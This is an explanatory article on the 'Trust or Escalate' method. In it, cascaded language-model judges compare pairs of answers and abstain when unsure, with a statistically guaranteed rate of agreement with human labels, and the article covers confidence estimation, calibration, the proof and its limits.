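# Trust or Escalate: LLM judges that abstain when unsure, with a guaranteed rate of human agreement

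## What does the method promise, and how does a case pass through it?

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to use language models to judge other language models' answers while holding the verdicts to a stated rate of agreement with people. A cheap model judges each case first, and its verdict counts only if the estimated chance that people would agree with it is high enough. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger, more expensive model. If the estimated chance is too low even for the strongest model, the system returns no verdict.

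Jaehun Jung of the University of Washington wrote *Trust or Escalate* with Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi, who were each affiliated with both the university and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They posted the paper online in July 2024 and published it at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, where it was an oral presentation.

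### Why a judge should be able to decline

People who build language models often need to know which of two systems gives better answers. The usual test is pairwise evaluation, which puts the same request to both systems and asks which answer is better. Human readers can judge this, but human evaluation is noisy, slow and costly, as Brahman (2025) pointed out in *Balancing Compliance and Reliability*, a talk on this work. Jung and colleagues open with the example of a million pairs. If a reader needs one minute per pair, a single vote on each takes almost 17,000 hours. At the $15 an hour that the researchers paid their own annotators, that comes to about $250,000, and a majority vote needs at least three readers per pair.

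Developers use an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates the output of other models. Judges are fast, cheap and often right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also lists the known faults: the order of the two answers affects the verdict, judges favor text they generated themselves, and agreement with people varies from task to task.

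At an error rate of 20%, people would overturn 200,000 of every million verdicts, and nothing in the output marks which ones. A judge's own stated confidence is a poor guide. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the confidence judges report significantly overstates how often they are correct. *SCOPE*, a 2026 paper on the same subject, still describes judges that favor whichever answer comes first and report high confidence when they are wrong.

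Jung and colleagues accept that some verdicts will be bad and try to work out which ones to keep, instead of trying to remove the biases. They call this approach selective evaluation. A case is one request with two answers to it. The judge returns a verdict on which answer is better, along with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the verdict is to match the human label. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, written λ. If no judge reaches its threshold, the system abstains, meaning it returns no verdict. Coverage is the share of all cases that get a verdict.

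The judge has to match the human label, which is the majority preference where several people looked at the case, or one person's preference where only one did. This is a modest standard, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, a user gives translations of four sentences into a made-up language, including "the chicken is white", and asks for "the cat likes chicken". One chatbot repeated the sentence for "the chicken is white". The other used the right words in the wrong order, so by the pattern of the examples its sentence means "the chicken likes the cat". Every annotator preferred the second answer, and so did GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in the experiments. That counts as full agreement, although both answers are wrong. In the other example, only 60% of the annotators preferred the winning summary of a post about credit cards, but a judge that picked the other summary would have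 been marked wrong.

The method therefore concerns what people prefer, and truth matters only to the extent that people reward it. Accordingly, the version of *Trust or Escalate* submitted to the conference limits its scope to pairwise comparisons in domains where quality is a matter of taste. It leaves absolute scoring and checking the steps of a mathematical argument to future work.

### The promise has two layers

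Before anything runs, the user picks two numbers. The risk tolerance, α, is the largest share of accepted verdicts that may differ from the human label. The error level, δ, is the allowed probability that the method sets its thresholds wrongly and misses that target. For a single judge, the inner layer of the promise is

P(verdict = human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and the outer layer is that this inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The cascade of several judges carries the same promise for all its accepted verdicts taken together.

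With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, the inner layer requires that at least 85% of accepted verdicts match the human label. That would be the whole promise if the user knew the judge's true rate of agreement at every possible threshold, because the user could then pick a threshold that gives 85%. In practice, the user has to infer those rates from a calibration set of a few hundred cases with human labels (500 in most of the experiments).

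A calibration set can make the judges look more reliable than they are. If a hundred teams used the same judges and each drew 500 labelled cases from the same pool, a few would happen to draw cases on which the judges do unusually well. Those teams would conclude that a low threshold is safe, and their accepted verdicts would match people less than 85% of the time. With δ = 0.1, the method limits the chance of this to one in ten for each team, so at most about ten of the hundred should end up below the target. A team cannot tell from its own calibration set whether it is one of them.

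The user has to set δ as well as a target agreement rate, because an 85% target alone doesn't specify how far to trust the thresholds that are supposed to deliver it. A finite sample can always be unrepresentative by chance, so only a system that never gives a verdict could meet the target with δ set to zero. A smaller α or δ generally raises the thresholds and lowers coverage.

The 85% is an average over all accepted verdicts, from those with near-total confidence to those that barely cleared the threshold, and the latter may well agree with humans less than 85% of the time. The promise also doesn't guarantee coverage, the share of pairs the system rules on. If it rules on 600,000 of the million pairs, up to 90,000 of those verdicts may differ from the human label without breaking the promise, which doesn't apply to the other 400,000 pairs. A system that abstained on every pair would meet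 the promise but be useless, so the method's value depends on the coverage it achieves at a given target.

### From judge to judge

Jung and colleagues call the whole procedure Cascaded Selective Evaluation. Their original cascade had three judges, in order of strength and price: Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI whose weights anyone can download, then OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, then OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold, which the method sets once, on the calibration set, before the real work starts. After that every case goes through the same loop:

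1. The first judge compares the two answers and produces a verdict and a confidence. (The confidence comes from prompting the judge several times with different example votes and averaging its answers, a technique the paper names Simulated Annotators.)
2. If the confidence is at or above that judge's threshold, the system records the verdict and moves on to the next case.
3. If not, the system drops the verdict and gives the case to the next judge, which starts afresh.
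4. If the last judge also falls short, the system records nothing. It has abstained.

Three invented cases show the possible paths. Assume that calibration produced thresholds of 0.90 for Mistral-7B, 0.85 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.80 for GPT-4-turbo.

In the first case, a user asks how many minutes there are in a day. Answer A gives 1,440 and shows the multiplication, while answer B talks about time zones and never gives a number. In the second, a user asks why a loop in a program never stops. Both answers sound expert, but A blames the wrong line. In the third, a user asks for a birthday verse for a colleague. Answer A is funny and answer B is warm.

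| Case | Mistral-7B (needs 0.90) | GPT-3.5-turbo (needs 0.85) | GPT-4-turbo (needs 0.80) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in a day | A, 0.96 | not used | not used | A |
| Endless loop | A, 0.61 | A, 0.74 | B, 0.91 | B |
| Birthday verse | B, 0.55 | A, 0.62 | A, 0.68 | abstain |

The method saves money by settling cases like the minutes question without calling an OpenAI model, but this also means that no stronger judge checks Mistral-7B's verdict. If that verdict had been wrong despite its confidence of 0.96, the error would have stood. The only protection against too many such errors is a threshold high enough to keep them rare.

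The loop question went to GPT-4-turbo, and only its verdict counts. The other two judges preferred A, so a majority vote would have chosen A, but the cascade discards their verdicts because neither judge's confidence reached its threshold.

All three judges compared the two answers for the birthday verse before the system abstained. An abstained case costs as much as one that GPT-4-turbo settles, and more than one that an earlier judge settles. If the system prompts each judge five times, the minutes question took five prompts and the verse took fifteen, including five to the most expensive model. The user can pay people to label abstained cases or leave them out of the comparison. Leaving them out changes what the comparison measures, because it then covers only cases on which some judge was confident.

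The examples that Jung and colleagues give from their tests follow the same paths. Mistral-7B settled the choice between a four-word answer and a full paragraph for the question "Who is Nicola Tesla?" GPT-4-turbo settled a question about when the American stock market would hit bottom, in favor of the answer that made no prediction. The cascade abstained on a pair of jokes about programmers, although three quarters of the annotators preferred the second joke. That was a clearer majority than for the credit card summary, which Mistral-7B judged correctly. An abstention therefore reflects the judges' low confidence, and in a single case it doesn't necessarily mean that people were more divided.

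In 2024 these three models were a sensible range from cheap to strong, but all are now old. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* page gives a retirement date of March 30, 2025 for the version used, though the company still offers the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, and the community tracker endoflife.date lists both as ended on that day. The procedure works with any ordered list of judges, but anyone who swaps in a newer judge has to calibrate again, because the thresholds depend on how particular models behaved on particular cases.

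### How this differs from two simpler habits

Selective evaluation lets the user fix the rate of human agreement in advance by accepting lower coverage. The paper argues against the common practice of using the strongest available judge on everything, which gives 100% coverage but only whatever agreement rate that model achieves on the material. Under that practice, a user who needs 85% agreement and has a judge that reaches 78%, roughly what GPT-4-turbo achieved on one set of chatbot conversations, can only wait for a better model.

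A more careful user might keep the strong judge and discard verdicts whose confidence falls below a hand-picked threshold. For an 85% target, the natural choice is 0.85. If the judge's confidence matched its actual rate of agreement with people, this would work and err on the safe side, since every accepted verdict would have at least an 85% chance of matching the human label. But if the judge is overconfident, verdicts marked 0.85 may match people only 70% of the time, and the user can't detect this without human labels.

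It is also not enough to pick the lowest threshold at which the judge disagrees with the collected labels no more than 15% of the time. The judge may happen to do better on that sample than on new cases, and this shortcut leaves no margin for that risk, which δ is meant to limit. When Jung and colleagues tried the shortcut with GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, it met the target in only about half of their repeated trials.

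## How does a judge estimate whether people would agree with it?

The cascade keeps or drops each verdict based on one number, the confidence. Developers usually get this number in one of two ways. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text. A judge that must answer "A" or "B" gives each letter a probability, and the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Jung and colleagues call this predictive probability. The second is to have the judge write down how sure it is, which they call verbalized confidence.

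Both estimates overstate how often people agree with the judge. Jung and colleagues tested them, leaving out ties, on human preferences from AlpacaEval, which covers general requests to a chat assistant, and TL;DR, which covers summaries of online posts. GPT-4-turbo matched the human label on 72.4% of the AlpacaEval cases. When its confidence was in the highest band, roughly 0.9 to 1, people agreed with only 76% of its verdicts under either estimate.

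### Two ways to score a confidence estimate

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence lies from actual agreement. To compute it, researchers sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the agreement rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |agreementₘ − confidenceₘ|

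Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in band m and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated judge scores 0. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.217 with predictive probability and 0.215 with verbalized confidence. If its confidence was too high in every band, it averaged about 94%, while people agreed with 72% of its verdicts.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks the verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen verdict that matches the human label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.642 with predictive probability and 0.550 with verbalized confidence.

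A judge can have a low ECE and still be useless for selective evaluation. If it matches people 72% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.72 on every case, its ECE is 0, but no threshold can pick out its better verdicts. In a similar case from *SCOPE*, the verbalized confidence of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, had an ECE of only 0.096 but an AUROC of 0.484. AUROC matters more for the cascade because calibration, which sets the thresholds from human labels, can correct for a judge that reports 0.99 where 0.85 would be right but can't fix a bad ranking.

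Overconfidence also appeared in newer judges, to widely varying degrees. Tian and colleagues had 14 models state their confidence on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labeled for correctness rather than human preference, in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 to 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on general questions and found that larger size and more reasoning effort usually improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

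### Simulated Annotators

GPT-4-turbo matches the majority preference about as often as an average human annotator does, yet it overestimates how often it will. Researchers who run human evaluations don't rely on one reader's feeling of certainty. They collect several votes and check whether the readers agree. Jung and colleagues imitate this with a single model:

1. Choose N human annotators and take K example votes from each. An example contains a request, two answers and that person's choice. In most of the experiments N and K were both 5.
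2. Write one prompt per annotator, containing that person's K votes and then the new case. The prompt explains that an annotator made these choices and tells the judge to predict the same annotator's verdict on the new case.
3. Run the N prompts and record the probability that the judge gives to each answer.
4. Average the probabilities over the N runs. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

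As a formula, the confidence on a case x is

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, Eⱼ)

where y is either answer, Eⱼ is the set of K votes from annotator j, and the sum runs over all N annotators.

Suppose five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.71. If the fourth run had given A 0.85 instead of favoring B, the confidence would have been 0.80. Five runs that all return 0.99 still average 0.99, so the method lowers confidence only where different examples lead the judge to different probabilities. Using N simulated annotators also takes N times as many prompts, though more annotators bring somewhat higher coverage.

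Many datasets have only one label per case, so it's impossible to tell which labels came from the same person. For these datasets, Jung and colleagues put a different set of example cases in each prompt and label each case with its majority label or its only one. The runs then differ in the examples they include rather than the person the judge imitates. Jung and colleagues used this version in their experiments on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers.

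The table gives the results for all three judges with individual annotators' votes.

| Judge and data | ECE, predictive probability | ECE, verbalized | ECE, Simulated Annotators | AUROC, predictive probability | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, Simulated Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.095 | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.058 | 0.581 | 0.505 | 0.632 |
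| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.075 | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4-turbo, TL;DR | 0.196 | 0.194 | 0.039 | 0.731 | 0.548 | 0.755 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TL;DR | 0.228 | 0.211 | 0.043 | 0.653 | 0.607 | 0.704 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 0.306 | 0.335 | 0.103 | 0.613 | 0.578 | 0.654 |

Simulated Annotators improved calibration in every case, and most for the weak judges. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B's predictive probability ranked verdicts slightly worse than chance, and Simulated Annotators raised its AUROC to 0.632. Mistral-7B's agreement with people also rose, from 61.8% to 68.4%.

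Jung and colleagues conclude that the weaker judges' confidence is now at least as good as GPT-4-turbo's under the usual estimates. This is true of ECE and roughly true of AUROC on AlpacaEval, but on TL;DR Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.654 against GPT-4-turbo's 0.731. An AUROC of 0.632 is also still modest, since it means that a randomly chosen bad verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen good one more than a third of the time.

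Trust or Escalate also tests alternatives on Mistral-7B that take more compute, because the judge writes out its reasoning 20 times per case. One averages the verdict probabilities that follow the 20 chains of thought. The others measure how much the chains vary in wording or meaning. Semantic entropy, which groups the chains by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups, had the best AUROC of these alternatives on AlpacaEval, at 0.572. On TL;DR it scored 0.650, close to the 0.654 of Simulated Annotators, which uses five one-word predictions instead of 20 pieces of written reasoning.

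### Does the gain come from imitating people?

Despite its name, Simulated Annotators got most of its improvement in ECE in these tests without learning from the examples how different people choose. Jung and colleagues kept the example cases but assigned the votes by coin toss, so the prompts contained no information about anyone's preferences. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo's ECE still fell from 0.217 to 0.113, compared with 0.095 with real votes. On TL;DR, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.079 with random votes and to 0.039 with real ones. Random votes therefore produced about 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and about 75% on TL;DR.

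On AlpacaEval, random votes raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.705, most of the way to the 0.723 reached with real votes. On TL;DR, random votes raised it only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real votes raised it to 0.755. Knowing which person cast which vote made little difference, since majority labels gave an AUROC of 0.718 on AlpacaEval and 0.755 on TL;DR.

Simulating diverse preferences does help, as Jung and colleagues conclude, but only a little. Most of the calibration gain must come from something else in the procedure. It could be the worked examples, the instruction to predict somebody's choice, or the averaging over several prompts, but the experiment changes all three at once. Jung and colleagues reported the random-vote test only for GPT-4-turbo, so it is also unclear how much real votes contribute to Mistral-7B's much larger gains.

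*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares a separately trained confidence estimator with the existing ones. Its results give some evidence that averaging is not the main cause, at least for ranking. With Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges, a single prompt based on one randomly chosen annotator came within about 0.02 of the AUROC of the full five-prompt average on all four datasets. The advantage of Simulated Annotators over predictive probability was also smaller than in the original tests. It was 0.02 or less on three of the datasets, and slightly negative for two of the judges on Chatbot Arena. The advantage was large only on HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, where it was between 0.07 and 0.10.

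So the method can be worth trying even without a record of individual annotators, but its benefit depends on the judge and the material.

### Which cases get low confidence?

A confidence estimate could have a decent AUROC and still depend on something superficial, such as how similar the two answers look. To check for this, Jung and colleagues drew 600 cases from Chatbot Arena and had three to five annotators vote on each. The 21 annotators had university degrees and had passed a qualification test. The researchers set the target agreement at 90% and compared the cases the cascade judged with those it abstained on.

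Human agreement, the share of annotators who sided with the majority, averaged 0.815 on cases where the judge abstained and 0.902 on cases it judged (p < 10⁻⁸ for the difference). The two groups did not differ significantly in the answers' length ratio (0.242 and 0.245) or word overlap (0.623 and 0.592).

This gap is larger than it looks, because even if annotators voted at random, the majority's share would average about 0.69 to 0.75 with three to five votes per case. Abstained cases are therefore much nearer to chance than judged ones. But people still clearly favored one answer in many of them, so the judges' own limits must account for part of the abstention. The check of length and word overlap also leaves out other superficial influences, including the order in which the judge sees the answers.

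### Correcting for the order of the answers

In the formula for Simulated Annotators, the new pair appears in the same order in all N prompts, so averaging the runs doesn't cancel the judges' bias toward the answer shown first. *SCOPE* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this bias by showing the judge every pair twice, once in each order.

Let p₁ be the probability the judge gives to one answer when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second. The average is p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2. That answer wins if p̄ is above 0.5, and the confidence is p̄ or 1 − p̄, whichever is larger. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to whatever comes first. Then p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, so the confidence is only 0.5. If a judge instead gives an answer 0.95 when it comes first and 0.85 when it comes second, the confidence is 0.90.

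*SCOPE* then converts the average into an uncertainty score called Bidirectional Preference Entropy:

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score is highest, about 0.69, when p̄ is 0.5, and drops to 0.20 when p̄ is 0.95. It ranks cases in exactly the same order as the confidence does, so any gain in ranking comes from swapping and averaging, not from the entropy formula.

The tests covered four open-weight judges on three sets of human preferences, with 2,000 cases from each set. In all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, ECE was lower and AUROC was higher than with predictive probability from a single order. The AUROC gains ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. Qwen2.5-14B benefited most, while Llama-3.1-70B, the largest judge, gained less than 0.01 on every dataset.

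The two-order method's reported lead over Simulated Annotators is bigger, with an AUROC of 0.777 against 0.600 for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, but the comparison is not quite fair. *SCOPE* implemented Simulated Annotators by counting votes instead of averaging probabilities. With five runs, this allows only three values, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the worked example above would score 0.8 instead of 0.71. Counting loses a lot of information, and when the researchers counted votes in the two-order method, its AUROC in the same test fell from 0.777 to 0.679.

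The same problem affects the coverage figures. With a risk tolerance of 0.10 on MT-Bench, *SCOPE* accepted between 25% and 54% of verdicts, depending on the judge. A single-judge version of *Trust or Escalate* with counted votes accepted between 17% and 23%. *SCOPE* also has a more lenient calibration rule. If a threshold accepts 100 calibration cases, up to nine may be wrong. This keeps the error rate at or below 10% on average over all the calibration sets a user might draw, but no δ limits how often an individual user's error rate exceeds 10%.

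Prompting the judge twice per case takes less compute than prompting it five times, but the method needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Swapping the order of the answers also doesn't help when a judge prefers the wrong answer in both positions. On JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are hard to spot, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of only 0.583, and *SCOPE* accepted 2.3% of its verdicts at a risk tolerance of 0.10.

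## Why does the agreement bound hold, and what does it assume?

The agreement guarantee holds even if the confidence estimate is poor, though a poor estimate lowers coverage. The guarantee comes from a statistical test on the calibration set that works with any confidence estimate. Jung and colleagues took the test from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a general method for choosing a model's settings so that its error rate stays below a limit.

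### Setting one judge's threshold

The disagreement risk R(λ) is the true share of verdicts with confidence of at least λ that differ from the human label. In the calibration set, the judge has confidence of at least λ on n cases, and its verdict differs from the human label on k of those.

Since the observed share k/n may be low by luck, the method uses an upper bound on R(λ). This is the highest risk at which k or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least δ:

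R⁺(λ) = sup { r : P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) ≥ δ }

Here Bin(n, r) is the number of disagreements in n independent cases if each case has probability r of disagreement. A threshold λ passes if R⁺(λ) is no higher than the risk tolerance α. The calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, so the bound holds for small samples too.

The user fixes a list of thresholds in advance and tests them from highest to lowest. Testing stops at the first failure, and the judge uses the last threshold that passed. This is fixed-sequence testing, a technique from clinical trial statistics.

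Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, and the calibration set gives these invented counts:

| Threshold λ | Cases at or above λ | Disagreements | Observed share | Upper bound | Disagreements allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | 2 | pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | 12.7% | 10 | pass |
| 0.85 | 150 | 20 | 13.3% | 17.6% | 16 | fail |

The judge's confidence threshold is 0.90. At 0.85, the observed share of disagreements is still under 15%, but this is weak evidence because a judge with a true risk of exactly 15% would do at least this well about a third of the time. The same share would pass with a larger sample, such as 200 disagreements in 1,500 cases.

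Very high thresholds have the opposite problem, because too few cases clear them. A judge with a 15% risk gets 14 cases in a row right about 10.3% of the time, and 15 about 8.7%. So even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 15 cases to pass. If the first threshold tested leaves fewer, the sequence fails immediately and the judge rules on nothing. Jung and colleagues suggest starting at 0.999, which only works if the judge is that confident on enough cases. In an image classification experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that left fewer than 25 cases.

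The order of the tests must not depend on the calibration data. A user can find a sensible starting point by running the judge on a separate batch of unlabeled cases, since this requires only the judge's confidences. The user can also start at several points on the list and divide δ among them.

### The proof and its missing step

For a single threshold λ fixed in advance, each calibration case that clears it is a random draw from all the cases that would clear it, so the number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution with risk R(λ). If R(λ) is above α, the threshold can pass only if the calibration set contains unusually few disagreements. The upper bound limits the probability of this to δ.

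*Trust or Escalate* proves the bound for a threshold fixed in advance, then substitutes the chosen threshold, λ̂, into the inequality. That step doesn't follow, because λ̂ depends on the same labels that the test used. If a user could test 20 unsafe thresholds, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and keep any that passed, at least one would pass 88% of the time. Tests on a single calibration set overlap heavily, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 10%. Jin and colleagues repeat this step when they restate the proof in an appendix.

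The theorem is nevertheless true for thresholds on a list fixed in advance, because of the rule to stop at the first failure. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general result, and Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) write out a proof in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an LLM judge it goes as follows:

1. List the thresholds in testing order: λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₘ.
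2. Let λⱼ be the first one whose true risk is above α. If there is none, every possible choice is safe.
3. Every threshold before λⱼ is safe, so the method can only choose an unsafe threshold if λⱼ passes. If λⱼ fails, testing stops there.
4. The position of λⱼ depends on the true risks and not on the calibration set. It is therefore a fixed threshold, even though nobody knows which one it is, and the bound for a single threshold applies to it.

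This gives

P(R(λ̂) > α) ≤ P(λⱼ passes) ≤ δ

which is the outer layer of the promise. Only one test can cause an error, however many thresholds are on the list, so a finer list doesn't use up any of δ.

The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Jung and colleagues rejected it because it could be too conservative. With 100 thresholds, each test would have an error level of 0.001, and none of the three thresholds in the table would pass. The threshold of 0.90 could have at most four disagreements instead of ten, and the threshold of 0.95 would fail even with no disagreements.

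### Must agreement rise with confidence?

The repaired proof doesn't use any relationship between confidence and agreement. Yet Jung and colleagues say that fixed-sequence testing is possible because the risk is nearly monotonic, meaning it tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin and colleagues call monotonicity an assumption of the guarantee and consider violations of it a structural weakness. They report such violations, as does *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026).

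Jung and colleagues adapted their proof from a 2021 paper on risk-controlling prediction sets. That paper's method assumed a monotonic risk, which is probably why theirs does too. Angelopoulos and colleagues removed the assumption by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. Einbinder and colleagues later showed that the 2021 method doesn't need the assumption either, as long as it goes through a list of settings fixed in advance and stops at the first failure.

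Monotonicity matters for coverage because it makes high-to-low a good order for testing thresholds. Suppose a judge is badly overconfident on a few cases, so that its risk is 20% on cases with confidence above 0.95 but only 10% on the much larger set above 0.85. With α = 0.15, the test at 0.95 will usually fail and end the sequence, so the judge abstains on every case even though 0.85 would have been safe. A better confidence estimate would recover those verdicts. But a poor ranking can't by itself make the method choose unsafe thresholds more often than δ allows; another assumption would have to fail.

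R(λ) also need not lose its monotonicity when agreement rises from one confidence band to the next less confident one, because it covers all verdicts above the threshold. If three equally large bands have agreement of 95%, 85% and 88%, from most to least confident, the third band has higher agreement than the second. But agreement across all verdicts above the threshold still falls as the threshold is lowered, from 95% to 90% to about 89%.

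### From one judge to a cascade

In a cascade, the method calibrates the judges one after another. The first judge gets its threshold from the whole calibration set. The cases on which its confidence falls short then form the calibration set for the second judge, and so on. Each judge's risk therefore concerns only the cases that reach it:

Rᵢ = P(verdict of judge i ≠ human label | cᵢ ≥ λᵢ, and cⱼ < λⱼ for every earlier judge j)

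where cᵢ is the confidence of judge i and λᵢ its threshold. The risk of the whole cascade is an average of these risks, weighted by how many verdicts each judge supplies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If every judge is within the risk tolerance, the cascade is too.

Each judge brings its own chance of an unlucky calibration. To keep the total at δ, the method tests each of M judges at an error level of δ/M. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

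P(R_cascade > α) ≤ P(R₁ > α) + … + P(R_M > α) ≤ M · δ/M = δ

This holds even if the judges tend to fail together, but each judge must pass a stricter test. With three judges and δ = 0.1, each has an error level of about 0.033. In the worked example, the limit at 0.95 falls from two disagreements to one, and the limit at 0.90 falls from ten to eight. Both thresholds still pass, but each has exactly as many disagreements as its limit allows. A threshold with no disagreements now needs 21 cases to pass instead of 15.

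The cascade proof treats the second judge's calibration cases as a random sample of the cases the first judge declines. It leaves open whether this holds, because the labels on some of those calibration cases helped decide which cases the first judge declines. In the worked example, the first judge's confidence is between 0.85 and 0.90 on 50 cases, and it got 12 of them wrong. Those errors made the test at 0.85 fail, and the same 50 cases then help calibrate the second judge.

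The effect is probably small, because it involves only the cases between the chosen threshold and the first threshold that failed, and on a finely spaced list there may be just one or two. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, these cases also make the second judge look worse than it is, so the error is on the safe side. But the proof doesn't establish either point. Using fresh labels for each judge would avoid the effect, though it would require splitting 500 labeled cases into three sets of about 167 or paying for more. A user could also follow Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose method covers several settings at once, and test whole combinations of thresholds in an order fixed in advance. Each test would then measure the risk of the complete cascade on the full calibration set, and no judge would depend on the cases left over from another. A good order is hard to find, and Angelopoulos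 and colleagues set aside part of the labeled data to find one.

### What has to be true of the cases and labels

The proof requires that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that developers often break this condition by calibrating on answers from known models and then evaluating new ones. The researchers tested the method under one such shift, and it held up. A change in the kinds of requests can matter as much as a change in the models. If the calibration set has many easy factual questions and the new cases are mostly creative writing, the calibrated threshold may not achieve the target rate of human agreement on the new cases.

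Independence can also fail within the calibration set. If 500 cases consist of 100 requests with five pairs of answers each, a judge that misunderstands one request may get all five pairs wrong. The binomial formula treats the five results as independent, so its margin is too narrow.

The judges, their prompts and the example votes in those prompts must stay the same after calibration, and the example votes should come from cases outside the calibration set. Otherwise the confidence scores partly depend on the labels used to test them. The same problem arises if a user calibrates five cascades on one set of labels and keeps the one with the best coverage. Each cascade has its own chance of passing by luck, so the user should divide δ by five.

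The labels also have to represent the people whose preferences matter. If students label the calibration set and doctors will use the results, the guarantee covers only agreement with the students. No statistical correction can fix this, because the data doesn't include the doctors' preferences.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies to the long-run disagreement rate, so the rate in a particular batch can exceed the bound. If the long-run rate is 13%, the rate in a batch of 200 accepted verdicts will exceed 15% about one time in six.

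The guarantee also does not extend to subgroups. Suppose the system accepts 800 verdicts on English requests, with 90% agreement, and 200 on Korean ones, with 65%. Overall agreement is exactly 85%, which meets a target of 85%, but a developer who cares about Korean users would be relying on verdicts that disagree with humans 35% of the time. Calibrating separately for each language would solve this if there are enough labels for each.

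For comparing models, the most important limit is that a cascade with high agreement can still give the wrong overall score. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 55%. The cascade gives a verdict on 600 of the comparisons, and people prefer A in 390 of these. Even if every verdict matches the human label, the measured win rate is 65%. It is too high because people prefer A in only 160 of the 400 comparisons on which the cascade abstains.

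Errors in the accepted verdicts can distort the score further. With a risk of 15%, 90 of the 600 verdicts may differ from the human label. If they all wrongly favor A, its measured win rate rises to 80%, and if they all wrongly favor B, it falls to 50%. Real errors are unlikely to be so one-sided, but they may not cancel out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that biases such as a judge's preference for its own answers can distort comparisons between models.

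People can correct for the abstentions by labeling a random sample of the abstained cases. If they prefer A in 40% of the sample, the estimate for all 1,000 comparisons is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%. This removes the bias caused by abstention but not the bias caused by wrong verdicts.

A user who mainly wants an overall score may do better with a method built for that purpose. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their judge rules on every case, and human labels show how often it errs in each direction. They describe it for judging answers correct or incorrect, but the same formula works for win rates:

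corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of verdicts for A, q₁ is the judge's accuracy on cases where people prefer A, and q₀ is its accuracy on cases where they prefer B. Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, so the judge is biased towards A. If A's true win rate is 55%, the judge will pick A in about 63% of cases, and the formula turns 0.63 back into 0.55. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the new and the labeled cases. The correction remains valid if A's true win rate is different in the new cases, as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same.

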